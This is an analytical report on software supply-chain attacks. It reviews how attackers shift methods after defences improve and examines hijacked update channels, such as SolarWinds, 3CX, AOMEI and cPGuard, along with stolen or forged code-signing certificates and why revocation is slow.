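Microsoft provided a good test when it decided to block macros, which are small programs inside Office documents. Criminals had long sent documents with malicious macros by email. Microsoft announced the blocks in October 2021 and February 2022. *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, a study by the email security company Proofpoint, found that email campaigns with macro attachments fell by about 66% from October 2021 to June 2022. Campaigns that used container files, which hold other files, or Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175%. At least ten of the groups Proofpoint tracks had begun to use shortcut files since February 2022. NCSC Ireland (2022), the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, judged the changes "almost certainly" a response to Microsoft.

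This was rapid displacement, but the attackers' new methods were similar to the old ones. They still emailed malicious attachments and relied on people to open them. Proofpoint's researchers saw the move coming but had trouble predicting which methods attackers would choose. They had also expected criminals to favour a type of Excel add-in, whose use rose only slightly.

Attackers changed their methods even less after action against booters, services that flood a website with traffic for a fee to knock it offline. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of several interventions on the number of attacks worldwide. When the forum HackForums closed its booter market in 2016, attacks fell for 13 weeks. A new forum took over some of the trade, but it had fewer than 800 members when it closed in 2018. After the FBI arrested operators and seized websites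 in December 2018, attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks.

In December 2022 and May 2023, police seized about 60 more booter addresses. *Taking Down Booters*, on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that over half of the sites in the first wave came back, typically within about 20 hours, as did all of those in the second. Visits to the revived sites were 80–90% below their earlier level, yet attacks worldwide recovered within about six weeks of the first wave, mostly through smaller services. The second wave had almost no measurable effect on attacks. Some operators gave up and looked for other income, such as freelance work, but most of the activity moved to near-identical services. This suggests that attackers who lose one exploit will first look for another.

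Card fraud is the best evidence for a longer move. Chip cards are hard to counterfeit, which protects payments in shops but does little for payments online or by phone. In Britain, fraud losses on these remote payments rose by 243% between 2001 and 2008, as shops adopted chip and PIN. By 2008 they made up 54% of all card fraud, according to ITPro's *Card-not-present fraud up 13 per cent*. Criminals also took British cards to countries with weaker security, and fraud abroad rose by 126% in one year, according to *UK card fraud on the rise*. But online shopping was also growing quickly, which would have increased online fraud even without chip cards.

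As chip cards spread in the United States, total remote fraud rose sharply, but the rate of remote debit-card fraud continued its long rise without a surge. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports that from 2015 to 2016, in-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, which looks like displacement. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) divides remote debit-card fraud by remote debit-card spending. On the largest networks, this rate rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 in the two years before chip cards arrived, and by less than two cents in the two years after.

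Hayashi offers two explanations. Criminals could still commit fraud in American shops, because cards kept their magnetic stripes and many payments needed no PIN. Banks and online merchants had also already adopted fairly good defences against remote fraud. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) supports the first explanation. In 2023, in-person fraud cost 14.2 cents per $100 on the largest debit networks, compared with 0.7 cents for cards in the European Economic Area. Company servers resemble the American shops, since attackers can still get in through old flaws and have little need to move to the update channel, while browsers are closer to the British case.

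### What we should see if attackers are moving

A rise in attacks on update channels would not by itself show that faster patching had caused it. AI may be making every kind of attack cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI has so far mostly sped up or scaled up existing methods, and warns that better detection could also explain rising counts. Displacement makes narrower predictions, which incident data can test:

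- Attacks on update channels should increase after fixes begin to reach machines faster. The macro case shows that criminals may move as soon as they hear of a change, so a lead of a few months would be no objection. A rise that began years earlier must have another cause.
- The attackers who move should mostly be those who relied on flaws in software that updates itself.
- Known flaws should account for a smaller share of break-ins, and update channels for a larger one. If both kinds of attack become more common, cheaper attacks are the likelier explanation. If both become rarer, the benefits of patching have spread.
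- Password theft, phishing and zero-days should increase before supplier attacks do, because they are more familiar. Among suppliers, package registries should suffer before vendors' build systems.
- Malicious releases should grow faster than releases in general. Registries carry more software every year, and a raw count of malicious packages could mislead in the same way as the dollar totals for card fraud.
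- Some identifiable groups should have dropped exploits for known flaws and taken up attacks on suppliers. This would be the strongest evidence, and it is the kind that Proofpoint had when it saw individual groups switch to shortcut files.

Amplification needs a separate test that doesn't depend on the number of attacks. If it occurs, malicious releases in channels with faster automatic updating should have reached a larger share of the machines than releases that stayed available for the same length of time in slower channels.

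## What has happened when attackers took over an update server or a vendor's build system?

Attackers took over several vendors' update channels years before AI sped up the search for flaws. Faster patching cannot have caused those attacks, so they show what to expect even if attackers don't change how they choose targets. The amplification argument depends on how many machines a malicious update reaches, and figures exist for some of these attacks. The attackers usually broke into either the update server or the build system.

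### M.E.Doc, 2017

In 2017 about 400,000 customers in Ukraine used M.E.Doc, a program for accounts and tax returns. On 27 June a program called NotPetya spread from those customers around the world and made the computers it reached unusable. The security company ESET found a backdoor in three official M.E.Doc updates, released in April, May and June. The attackers could therefore run code on customers' machines for more than two months before they destroyed anything. ESET thought they must have had M.E.Doc's source code.

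Cisco's Talos researchers later examined the servers of M.E.Doc's maker and found that the intruders had used an administrator's stolen credentials. For just over three hours on 27 June, the intruders had forwarded customers' update requests to their own server. The company at first denied that its software was responsible.

Inside each network, NotPetya spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March and partly with passwords it found on infected machines. Prompt patching would have closed the first route but not the second, and it would not have stopped the malicious update that brought NotPetya in. The attackers used both a malicious update and a known flaw, which does not fit the idea that attackers use one instead of the other. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over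 the attack.

### CCleaner and ASUS, 2017 to 2019

CCleaner removes unneeded files from Windows computers. The security company Avast bought CCleaner's maker in July 2017 and later reported that intruders had been in the maker's network since March and had reached the build system. The altered version of CCleaner had a valid signature and was available from 15 August to 12 September. Another security company, Morphisec, noticed it through its customers' alerts and told Avast.

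Avast counted 2.27 million users of the altered version, but the attackers sent further malware to only about 40 computers, at technology and telecoms companies. Researchers suspected a Chinese group because parts of the code resembled the group's earlier tools.

CCleaner had about 130 million users at the time, so the compromised version reached fewer than 2% of them in four weeks. The share was probably this low partly because the free edition did not update itself and the malicious code ran only in the 32-bit Windows version.

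ASUS, the Taiwanese computer maker, installs an updater on the machines it sells. Between June and November 2018, attackers used it to deliver altered versions of the updater from ASUS's servers, with valid ASUS signatures. Kaspersky, the Russian security company that discovered the attack in January 2019, found the altered program on 57,000 of its customers' machines and estimated the total at over a million. ASUS said only a small number of devices were affected.

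The program looked for about 600 particular computers, which it recognised by their network hardware's identification numbers, and did nothing noticeable on the rest. Kaspersky linked it to Barium, a group that other researchers associate with China. The CCleaner attackers had also singled out ASUS, and Kaspersky said they may have first got into the company that way.

### SolarWinds and 3CX, 2020 to 2023

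The SolarWinds attackers inserted a backdoor into the company's Orion product only while a build was running. According to academic analyses cited by Enyedi, weak isolation of the build systems was partly to blame.

SolarWinds began releasing the altered versions in March 2020, and nobody outside noticed until December, when the security company FireEye investigated a breach of its own network. US officials found that the attackers had gone on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, under 1% of the roughly 18,000 customers with the altered software. In April 2021 the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

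SolarWinds told investors that about 33,000 customers had maintenance contracts for Orion during the period and that fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed an altered version. At most about 55% of customers therefore took the update in about nine months. In this case, slow updating protected nearly half of them.

3CX makes telephone software that about 600,000 companies used in 2023. Mandiant, which investigated an attack on 3CX for the company, traced it to an employee who had installed X_TRADER, a program for financial traders, on a personal computer. Attackers had already tampered with X_TRADER, which its maker had discontinued in 2020 but still offered for download. The attackers used the employee's credentials to enter 3CX's network and reach the systems that built its Windows and Mac programs. This was the first time Mandiant had seen one software supply-chain attack lead to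 another.

Customers' security programs began flagging the signed 3CX application on 22 March 2023. Many people took the warnings for false alarms for about a week, until the security company CrowdStrike published a warning on 29 March. No one has published a reliable count of the machines that installed the altered versions. Kaspersky found additional malware on fewer than ten of them, mostly at cryptocurrency companies. Mandiant attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea.

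### Notepad++, 2025

Notepad++ is a free text editor that many programmers use. In February 2026 its developer, Don Ho, reported that attackers had interfered with its updates from June to December 2025. They had broken into the hosting company's server without changing the program's own code. This let them redirect selected users' update requests to their own server, and older versions of the updater did not check what that server sent back well enough to reject it.

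According to the hosting company, the intruders seem to have lost access to the server on 2 September, when routine maintenance updated its core software. This patching did not end the attack, because they still held credentials for other internal services, which let them redirect updates until 2 December.

In the Notepad++ attack, Kaspersky saw infections on about a dozen machines, at organisations in places such as Vietnam, the Philippines and El Salvador. Several researchers judged that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Rapid7 identified as Lotus Blossom. They chose their victims before sending anything, whereas the CCleaner and ASUS attackers infected very large numbers of computers and then picked out a few. As a result, far fewer people had a chance to notice the Notepad++ attack.

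### AOMEI Backupper, 2026

The attackers who compromised AOMEI instead kept each attack short. AOMEI Backupper makes backup copies of Windows computers, and its Hong Kong-registered maker also uses it to show customers promotional pop-ups. The program regularly fetches a small configuration file from AOMEI's servers that tells it which promotional material to download. Between April and July 2026, the attackers repeatedly changed the configuration so that the program fetched their malware, then restored the original files five to ten minutes later. Google Cloud's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026), by Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, describes this as the first supply-chain compromise they had seen with such short windows.

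ManageEngine, which sells security and IT-management software, discovered the attack. Santharam, Kumar and Somasundaram (2026) report in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* that on 28 May ManageEngine's monitoring software recorded Backupper installing Radmin, a commercial tool for controlling a computer remotely, at one customer. The same thing happened at a second customer in another country. The two organisations shared no infrastructure, administrators or suppliers.

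One of them raised the matter on 7 June. By then the malicious installer had deleted itself, and a search of VirusTotal, a large public collection of suspicious files, found no copy, so the researchers worked from their software's record of which program had started which. The record showed that AOMEI's own pop-up system had unpacked and launched the installer in the usual way.

Santharam and colleagues stress that the attackers exploited no software defect. Prompt patching would not have helped Backupper's users. Backupper did not check who had written its configuration files. It compared each download with a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, but it read the expected checksum from the same unprotected configuration file. Anyone who could change that file could make a malicious download pass. Radmin was genuine, and the researchers found no evidence that it ever ran.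 The attackers got access through a backdoor placed beside it.

*AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* (Martin and Greig, 2026) describes how AOMEI responded when ManageEngine warned it in June. According to ManageEngine, AOMEI first suggested that someone had intercepted the files on their way to customers. AOMEI says it investigated and corrected some possible weaknesses but could not find the root cause. The attackers attacked at least twice more.

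In July, ManageEngine told AOMEI exactly when one episode had happened. AOMEI's staff used that time to find traces of the intrusion by searching server logs and comparing files. Someone who checked the server at almost any other time would have seen only the correct files.

AOMEI says it then updated the server and has found no malicious files since, but ManageEngine had not independently confirmed that the attackers were gone. On 20 October AOMEI told Martin and Greig that it had not yet identified or notified the infected customers. Google had notified the victims it knew of, who were in almost a dozen countries and worked in IT services, telecommunications and higher education. Google thought the true number of victims was probably higher, because anyone whose program checked in during a window received the malware, and there were probably windows nobody saw. Google's researchers also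 found attempts against AnyViewer, AOMEI's remote-desktop product, but AOMEI says it saw nothing abnormal there.

The attackers are unknown. The malware stopped if the computer appeared to be in China or if its location was unclear. ManageEngine's researchers warn that this does not show where the attackers were, since the attackers may have wanted to avoid the local police or mislead investigators.

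In an attack like this, the share of machines reached depends heavily on how often the program checks its server. Suppose machines check at random times and a false file is available for ten minutes. If each machine checks once a day, about 0.7% of them will fetch the file, but if each checks once an hour, about 17% will. AOMEI hasn't published how often Backupper checks or how many copies are in use, so outsiders can't work out the real share. Still, frequent checking makes a very short attack worthwhile, even when customers install updates no faster than before.

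### cPGuard, 2026

cPGuard protects Linux servers that host websites. On 2 November 2026 an attacker used its update channel to put a backdoor on about 2,950 of them. The maker, OPSSHIELD, published an unusually detailed account within days. Duggan (2026), in *cPGuard's Own Update Channel Shipped a Root Backdoor to About 2,950 Servers*, gives the company's timeline, in UTC:

| Time | What happened |
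|---|---|
| 1 November, 15:38 | The attacker begins to probe the billing portal |
| 16:34 | The attacker registers as a customer under a false identity and orders a free trial |
| 21:17 | The attacker installs the trial on a private server and studies it |
| 21:40 and 21:51 | cPGuard flags and bans the attacker |
| 22:58 | The attacker can run commands on the billing and licensing server |
| 2 November, 02:04 to 02:09 | The attacker uploads the false update |
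| 02:08 | Customers' servers start to install it |
| 02:13 | The attacker copies three of the company's cloud servers |
| 03:20 | The last logged installation |

The attacker uploaded the update with a stolen access key. OPSSHIELD said in its first notice, *cPGuard security advisory* (2026), that it did not know how the attacker had obtained the credentials. Antipov (2026), in *Обновление cPGuard за 72 минуты поставило бэкдор почти на 3000 Linux-серверов*, reports that the key was stolen after the break-in at the billing server. Either the servers running cPGuard did not check a separate signature, or the attacker could produce one. The servers ran the false update as root, the account with full control of a Linux machine.

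The script collected password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to guess offline), login keys and the administrator's command history, and sent them to OPSSHIELD's own licensing server, where the attacker could pick them up. By late on 2 November the attacker had taken 32 files, each from a different customer's server, according to The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026). Those servers were about 1% of the ones that ran the script, though the company called the count an early estimate. The attacker also copied the details of about 7,900 billing accounts.

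OPSSHIELD sent the repair through the same update channel. The new version removes the backdoor but cannot invalidate any stolen passwords, so administrators also had to change passwords and keys.

It is less clear how the attack ended. OPSSHIELD says it detected the attack within 12 hours of the false updates going out, but the logged installations stop after 72 minutes. Its first notice also shows sample log lines in which affected versions install over a period of ten hours. These lines may only be illustrations, but they don't fit the 72-minute window.

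On these figures, the false update reached about 41 servers a minute. OPSSHIELD warned that servers check for updates at intervals, so some may have missed it. Without the total number of cPGuard servers, we can't work out what share it reached or compare that share with the half of Orion's customers and the 2% of CCleaner's users. The incident does show that an attack can affect thousands of a vendor's customers in little more than an hour.

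OPSSHIELD also attributed the attacker's speed to AI tools, which it said attackers now use to find weak points, read unfamiliar code and write their own tools "in hours instead of weeks" (Zorz, 2026, *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*). As evidence, it noted that only about ten hours passed between the first probe and the false update.

This is weak evidence. A skilled person could plausibly have done the same, particularly with some earlier knowledge of the billing software, and the timeline starts only with the first probe the company found in its records. Nearly five hours passed between the order for the free trial and its installation, which looks more like a person taking a break than an automated attack, though it could have other causes. The fastest step, from the first attempts on a particular part of the portal to control of the server, took eight minutes,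 but an attacker with a method prepared in advance would also be that quick. OPSSHIELD could make a better case with traces of AI-written tools or of commands issued faster than a person can type.

AI may well have helped the attacker, but that would not show that faster patching drove the attacker to target a supplier. The attacker seems to have got in through a flaw in the supplier's website. OPSSHIELD has patched two possible entry points but does not know which of them, if either, the attacker used.

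### Other cases

Antipov compares cPGuard with an earlier hijack of updates to Smart Slider 3 Pro, an add-on for WordPress websites. In August 2026 Kaspersky found malware spreading through software updates to Android-based car dashboard screens. *Android Car Systems Infected With Malware Through Software Updates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the infected units became part of a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and relayed other people's internet traffic.

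Some attackers break in without, as far as anyone knows, sending out a malicious update. *Jewelbug*, a report on a Chinese hacking group of that name, describes a break-in at a Russian company where the group reached the code repository and build systems, which it could have used to attack the company's customers. Such cases seldom become public because customers see nothing wrong, so the known takeovers probably undercount how often attackers have been in a position to send a malicious update.

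### Updaters that outlive their makers

Time4Popcorn, one of many offshoots of Popcorn Time, an app for easily watching pirated films, lost its developers years ago, but its updater kept running on people's computers and checking for new versions. According to Arghire (2026), in *Dead Popcorn Time Updater Put Millions of Computers at Risk of Takeover*, the updater started with the computer and ran whatever code its update address supplied, with full privileges.

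The web addresses it contacted had been abandoned. Anyone who registered one could have taken control of the machines without breaking into anything. The connection was also unencrypted, so someone on the network between a computer and the server could have replaced the server's reply.

Researchers at the security company Eye Security registered one of the addresses and used it to send an update that switched the updater off. Arghire puts the number of systems at two million, and *Forgotten Popcorn Time updater left up to 350,000 Macs exposed* (Chawake, 2026) puts the number of exposed Macs at up to 350,000. On Windows the update stopped the updater and deleted nothing, according to InternetUA's *Дослідники вимкнули Time4Popcorn через ризик створення ботнету* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Verge. The researchers accepted that changing other people's computers without asking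 raised ethical questions, but said the only alternative was to do nothing.

The intervention removed one danger but left others. Gridinsoft's *Is Popcorn Time Safe?* points out that the application still contains an obsolete browser engine, and that disabling the updater does not prove that a particular computer is clean. Malware could have arrived earlier, through the updater or by another route.

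The supplier in this case no longer existed, so there was none to attack. Automatic updating is spreading to products of every kind, and some of their makers will close while the updaters keep running. Those updaters are safe only while someone trustworthy controls the address they contact, or if they require a signature that a new owner of the address cannot make.

### How the cases compare

The table leaves out Popcorn Time, since researchers stepped in before any known attack, and the cases with little public detail.

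| Case | What the attackers controlled | How long | Known reach | Suspected attacker | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc, 2017 | Source code and update server | Altered versions over more than two months; server redirected for about three hours | No firm count; about 400,000 customers | Russian military intelligence | Victims, then outside researchers |
| CCleaner, 2017 | Build system | Four weeks | 2.27 million users | Chinese group | Morphisec |
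| ASUS, 2018 | Signing and update servers | About five months | Over a million machines (estimate) | Barium, linked to China | Kaspersky |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Build system | About nine months | Fewer than 18,000 customers | Russian foreign intelligence | FireEye, itself a victim |
| 3CX, 2023 | Build systems | Weeks | No reliable count | Group linked to North Korea | Customers' security software |
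| Notepad++, 2025 | Hosting server | About six months | Selected users; about a dozen machines seen | Chinese state-sponsored group | Outside researchers |
| AOMEI, 2026 | Configuration files on update servers | Five to ten minutes at a time, April to July | Not published | Unknown | ManageEngine |
| cPGuard, 2026 | Update storage | 72 minutes | About 2,950 servers | Unknown | The vendor |

Only OPSSHIELD discovered its own compromise. In the other seven cases, customers or outside researchers noticed the attack first, and M.E.Doc, 3CX and AOMEI responded to the first warnings by denying the problem or offering another explanation. Vendors may therefore take much longer to withdraw a malicious release than the three hours in the earlier example of amplification.

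Six of the eight attacks were over before April 2026, when the number of fixes for AI-found flaws began to climb steeply. The attacks on AOMEI began that month, so they would have needed preparation before the new fixes reached anyone. Criminals can react to a change within months, as they did when Microsoft blocked macros, but only the cPGuard attack clearly came later. Its victims were web servers, which attackers can often still enter through old flaws.

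## What has followed the theft of code-signing keys?

The attackers at CCleaner and SolarWinds did not have to steal a signing key, because the companies' own systems signed the altered programs. Attackers without access to a vendor's build have obtained valid signatures in four other ways: stealing a company's private key, sending files to a company's signing service from inside its network, obtaining a certificate under a false identity, and forging a certificate. A thief needs the private key because the matching certificate is public and comes with every program its owner signs. Headlines nonetheless tend to call all four methods "stolen certificates".

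### Stolen keys

In June 2010 a security company reported Stuxnet, malware built to sabotage industrial equipment, probably in Iran. Stuxnet hid its files using a driver, a program that runs in the most privileged part of Windows. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* dates the first signed driver to 25 January 2010. The attackers signed it with a key belonging to Realtek, a Taiwanese chip maker. The certification authority Verisign revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July. The next day ESET found a Stuxnet driver signed with the key of another Taiwanese company, JMicron, and Verisign revoked that certificate on 22 July.

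Nobody has published proof of how the keys were stolen. Symantec suspected that someone had physically entered both companies, whose premises were close together. *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions*, on Kaspersky's Securelist site, raises two other possibilities, an insider and ordinary password-stealing malware.

In February 2022 a group called LAPSUS$ broke into the chip maker NVIDIA and later published some of the files it had taken, including two code-signing certificates with their keys. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* reported that, within days, researchers found malware signed with them. Both certificates had expired, but Windows could still load drivers signed with them. MalwareBazaar, a public database of malicious files, has a detection rule for programs that carry NVIDIA's leaked certificate and date from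 after the leak. The rule had matched 45 submitted files by 19 March 2026, the date of the latest match. The count is a poor guide to how many computers were infected, but it shows that criminals were still using the key, or at least files signed with it, four years later.

Other companies have replaced certificates without knowing whether anyone could use the keys. In December 2022 an intruder copied GitHub code repositories containing encrypted signing certificates for two of its programs, GitHub Desktop and the text editor Atom. GitHub found no sign that anyone had decrypted the certificates, but revoked them in February 2023. A year later AnyDesk, which makes remote-control software, announced a break-in to its production systems. The Hacker News' *AnyDesk Hacked* (2024) quotes the company as saying it had begun replacing its code-signing certificate and would soon revoke the old one.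 The reported break-in does not establish that the key was stolen.

### Signatures on request

In July 2012 intruders obtained Adobe's signature on malicious tools without holding its key. Adobe kept the key in special hardware, as the CA/Browser Forum now requires of every publisher. The intruders broke into one Adobe machine, moved to a build server that was allowed to request signatures, and requested them the same way Adobe's software did. In an account quoted by Esler (2012) in *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th*, the company admits that the server did not meet Adobe's configuration standards and that Adobe's checks had missed this.

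Adobe knew of two malicious tools that the intruders had signed, one of which extracted password hashes from Windows. It found no changes to the source code that the build server could reach. Because hardware held the signing keys, the intruders could sign nothing more once Adobe had shut down the signing system. NVIDIA could not stop the thieves this way, since they had copies of its keys.

### Certificates under a false identity

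An attacker can also get a certificate by posing as a legitimate company to a certification authority. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that had been selling signatures to other criminals since at least May 2025. Customers uploaded their malware and received it back signed. Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities to pass the checks for Microsoft's own signing service. The group created more than a thousand certificates, each valid for 72 hours.

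Customers paid the service between $5,000 and $9,000, and those on more expensive plans were served first. One customer, a ransomware group that Microsoft calls Vanilla Tempest, bought advertisements that led people looking for Microsoft Teams to fake download pages. The signed installer on those pages opened a backdoor, which the group sometimes used to install ransomware. Microsoft revoked the certificates and disrupted the service in May 2026.

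A case at the certification authority DigiCert in April 2026 falls between impersonation and theft. An attacker sent DigiCert's support staff a malicious file disguised as a customer's screenshot and got into two of their computers. From there the attacker could read the codes customers use to collect certificates they have ordered. A code and an approved order were enough to obtain a certificate in the customer's name, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026). DigiCert had properly checked the customers' identities but gave the certificates to someone else.

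DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, 27 of which it tied to the attacker. Outsiders had reported 11 of those 27 after finding malware signed with them. DigiCert contained the first infected computer within a day but missed the second for almost two weeks. It said it was lucky that a researcher had persisted with the reports.

It is hard to tell from such figures how common signed malware is, or whether it is growing. Kaspersky's researchers already described tens of thousands of signed malicious programs in 2010. Microsoft counted certificates, while MalwareBazaar counted submitted files, and one certificate can sign any number of files. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities*, a catalogue of attackers' methods, lists groups that stole certificates and others that used certificates issued to fake companies, but not how often they did so. The known cases suggest that criminals now get far more certificates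 by impersonation than by stealing keys. That would make sense, since Fox Tempest could get new certificates whenever it liked, while a key thief has to find another victim once the authority revokes the certificate.

### Flame's forged certificate

Flame, a spying program discovered in May 2012, carried a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft. Its makers obtained the certificate without stealing Microsoft's key, by exploiting a weakness in how certificates are signed. An authority signs a hash of the certificate, which is a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. If two certificates have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid on the other. Finding such a pair, called a collision, should be practically impossible, but researchers had been able to do it since 2004 for MD5, an old hash method.

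In 2008, the cryptographer Marc Stevens and his colleagues used an MD5 collision to create a false certification authority. This persuaded Microsoft and others to ban MD5 signatures by certification authorities from January 2009. But Microsoft kept using MD5 in a service that issued certificates to business customers for managing software licences. According to Stevens's analysis, published by his Dutch research institute, CWI (2012), Flame's makers apparently used a collision against that service in February 2010 and obtained a certificate that could sign Windows updates.

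Stevens judged the work world-class because the makers had used a new kind of collision rather than the one he had published. But he also thought that any knowledgeable attacker could have exploited Microsoft's oversight in a simpler way since June 2009, when his team released its own program. Stevens and Microsoft both reported that the licensing service had also been giving its customers certificates that could sign code without any collision.

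Microsoft withdrew trust from the certificates that the service relied on. Reavey (2012) explained in Microsoft's *Security Advisory 2718704* that to imitate Windows Update, an attacker needed a false certificate and also had to intercept the traffic between the victim's computer and Microsoft.

### A stolen key that could not sign programs

In July 2023 Microsoft disclosed that a Chinese group had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of about 25 organisations, including US government agencies. The key signed login tokens, which are short messages that identify a logged-in user to an online service. The group could use it to pose as any of the affected users, but not to make a computer accept a program, so the theft did not put the update channel at risk.

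The repair was also simpler. Microsoft's own servers check the tokens, so Microsoft could stop accepting the key in one place. With signed code, the computers that install or run a program check its signature, so notice that a certificate has been revoked has to reach every one of them.

### Why revocation is slow and incomplete

An authority revokes a certificate by adding it to a public list of certificates that computers should stop trusting. The private key still works, and revocation takes effect only if a computer checks the list and acts on it. In 2010 Securelist said that Windows would still load Stuxnet's drivers without any warning after the revocations. Revocation only stopped the attackers from signing more malware with those certificates. Two years later Adobe told its customers that marking its certificate as untrusted on a Windows computer did not stop the malicious tools from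 running, according to a reader comment beneath Esler's post that quotes the company. MITRE ATT&CK lists Mustang Panda, a Chinese group, as having used revoked certificates.

Certificates expire, and if signatures expired with them, a sound program would fail its check once its maker's certificate ran out. Signers therefore usually get a timestamp, in which an outside service certifies when they signed. A computer can then accept the signature for years afterwards, because the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

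As a result, the authority has to decide from what date a revocation applies. The malicious tools signed with Adobe's certificate carried timestamps of 25 and 26 July 2012. According to Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012), the revocation took effect on 4 October and covered everything signed with the certificate after 10 July. If Adobe had chosen a date in August, the tools' signatures would have remained valid. Going back to December 2010, when the certificate became valid, would have invalidated the signatures on almost two years of genuine Adobe programs. Even with the July date, Adobe had to reissue the affected products with a new certificate.

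DigiCert had an easier decision, because an attacker who collects a certificate has signed no genuine software with it. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that DigiCert dated the revocations back to the day of issue. Fox Tempest's certificates lasted only three days but were still worth buying, because a timestamped signature stays valid after its certificate expires. For the same reason, Microsoft had to revoke certificates that had mostly expired already.

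NVIDIA's expired certificates worked for a different reason. Windows requires a timestamp for expired certificates issued after 29 July 2015, but its rules are looser for older ones, such as NVIDIA's.

Even a planned replacement of signing certificates can cause problems. Microsoft is replacing some of its own because they are expiring, and its *Preparing the Windows ecosystem for next-generation code signing* (2026) warns that this may cause some applications to fail, even where Windows accepts the new signatures as valid.

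### OpenAI's two replacements in 2026

OpenAI replaced signing certificates twice in two months. On 31 March 2026 attackers published a malicious version of axios, a JavaScript component that many programs use. OpenAI's automated process for signing its Mac applications, which had access to the signing certificate, downloaded and ran the malicious version. OpenAI replaced the certificate, although its *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably did not get it because of the order in which the steps ran.

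In May, malware from another component, TanStack, infected the computers of two OpenAI employees and reached some of the company's source-code repositories, which contained signing certificates. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware sent out a limited amount of credential material and that OpenAI was replacing its keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. After the axios incident, OpenAI had begun introducing settings that would have blocked the download, but the two computers did not have them yet.

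OpenAI found no malware signed in its name and no change to its published software after either incident. Even so, these are the clearest cases of how an attack on a package registry can reach code-signing keys, the last safeguard of a vendor's own update channel. The attackers did not have to single out OpenAI in either case, because it had installed the same component as many other companies.

OpenAI waited about a month each time before revoking the old Mac certificate, because revocation would block new downloads and first launches of older versions. It could wait because Mac applications normally also need notarization, in which Apple scans a program and records its approval. OpenAI arranged for Apple to stop notarizing anything new under the old certificate, so macOS would by default block a fake application even if a thief had the key.

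During that month, users needed to install a version signed with the new certificate. Most could get it through the applications' built-in updaters. Fast updating therefore helps a vendor recover from a stolen key, even though it also spreads a malicious release faster.

### Keys in hardware

Updates cannot replace some signing keys. In April 2023 MSI, a Taiwanese maker of computers and circuit boards, disclosed a cyberattack. A criminal group demanded a ransom and published stolen files in May. The security company Binarly found private keys in the files, including some that signed firmware for 57 MSI products and others for Boot Guard, an Intel feature, on more than a hundred.

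Boot Guard lets the processor check the firmware before running it. The computer's maker generates a pair of keys, signs its firmware with the private one and permanently records a fingerprint of the public one in the machine's chips. After that, neither the maker nor an intruder who controls the operating system can change which key the machine trusts. The check runs before the operating system or an internet connection is available, so the machine can't look up a revocation list. MSI could use new keys for later models, but the machines already sold will accept firmware signed with the leaked ones for as long as they run.

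Someone still has to install firmware signed with the leaked keys, and MSI advised its customers to download firmware only from its official website. The security of that website now matters more to those customers, because a signature check can no longer distinguish MSI's firmware from firmware signed by a thief.

### Is a stolen key enough to deliver an update?

To deliver a false update signed with a stolen key, an attacker also needs control of the vendor's update server, control of the network between that server and the victim, or a person willing to click. Stuxnet carried drivers signed with a key stolen from Realtek, but it arrived on removable drives and spread through flaws in Windows, without using Realtek's update servers.

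Four attacks with files that looked like genuine updates or downloads show how much difference the signature made:

| Case | Whose signature the file carried | How it reached victims | Would a check for the maker's own signature have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flame, 2012 | Microsoft's, through a forged certificate | Intercepted traffic to Windows Update | No |
| False Adobe plug-in, 2025 | An unrelated Chinese company's | Hijacked web traffic and a click | Yes |
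| EmEditor, 2025 | Another company's | The maker's own website | Yes |
| DAEMON Tools, 2026 | The maker's | The maker's own website | No |

The false Adobe plug-in was part of a spying campaign against diplomats in Southeast Asia. Whitsell (2025), in *Deception in Depth*, attributes the campaign to a group linked to China and describes a web page that told visitors to install missing plug-ins and explained how to get past Windows' warnings. The plug-in's signature was valid but named a company in Chengdu. Google had found 25 malicious files signed in that company's name, the earliest from January 2023, but could not tell whether the company was a victim or an accomplice.

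For almost three days in December 2025, the download button on the website of the text editor EmEditor led to a malicious installer. ThaiCERT's *EmEditor Users at Risk After Download Button on Official Website Was Tampered* (2025) explains that the file was signed, but not by EmEditor's maker. Jamodkar's *When Trust Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026) adds that the tampered website served the installer selectively. The attackers did not have EmEditor's signing key, but control of the server was enough to infect people who downloaded the program by hand and did not check the signer's name.

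From about 8 April to 5 May 2026, the official website of DAEMON Tools, which lets a computer treat a disc image as a physical disc, offered installers containing three altered programs with the maker's genuine signature, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-8398*. Checking the signature would therefore not have revealed the change. Neowin's *DAEMON TOOLS supply chain attack ongoing since April, thousands affected* (2026) reports that the maker blamed interference in its build environment. The maker released a clean version within 12 hours of hearing about the problem.

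An attacker needs both the maker's signature and a way to deliver the update, unless the updater's checks are inadequate, as they were at AOMEI and in older versions of Notepad++. A build system can supply both, which gives a capable attacker a good reason to target it rather than the key.

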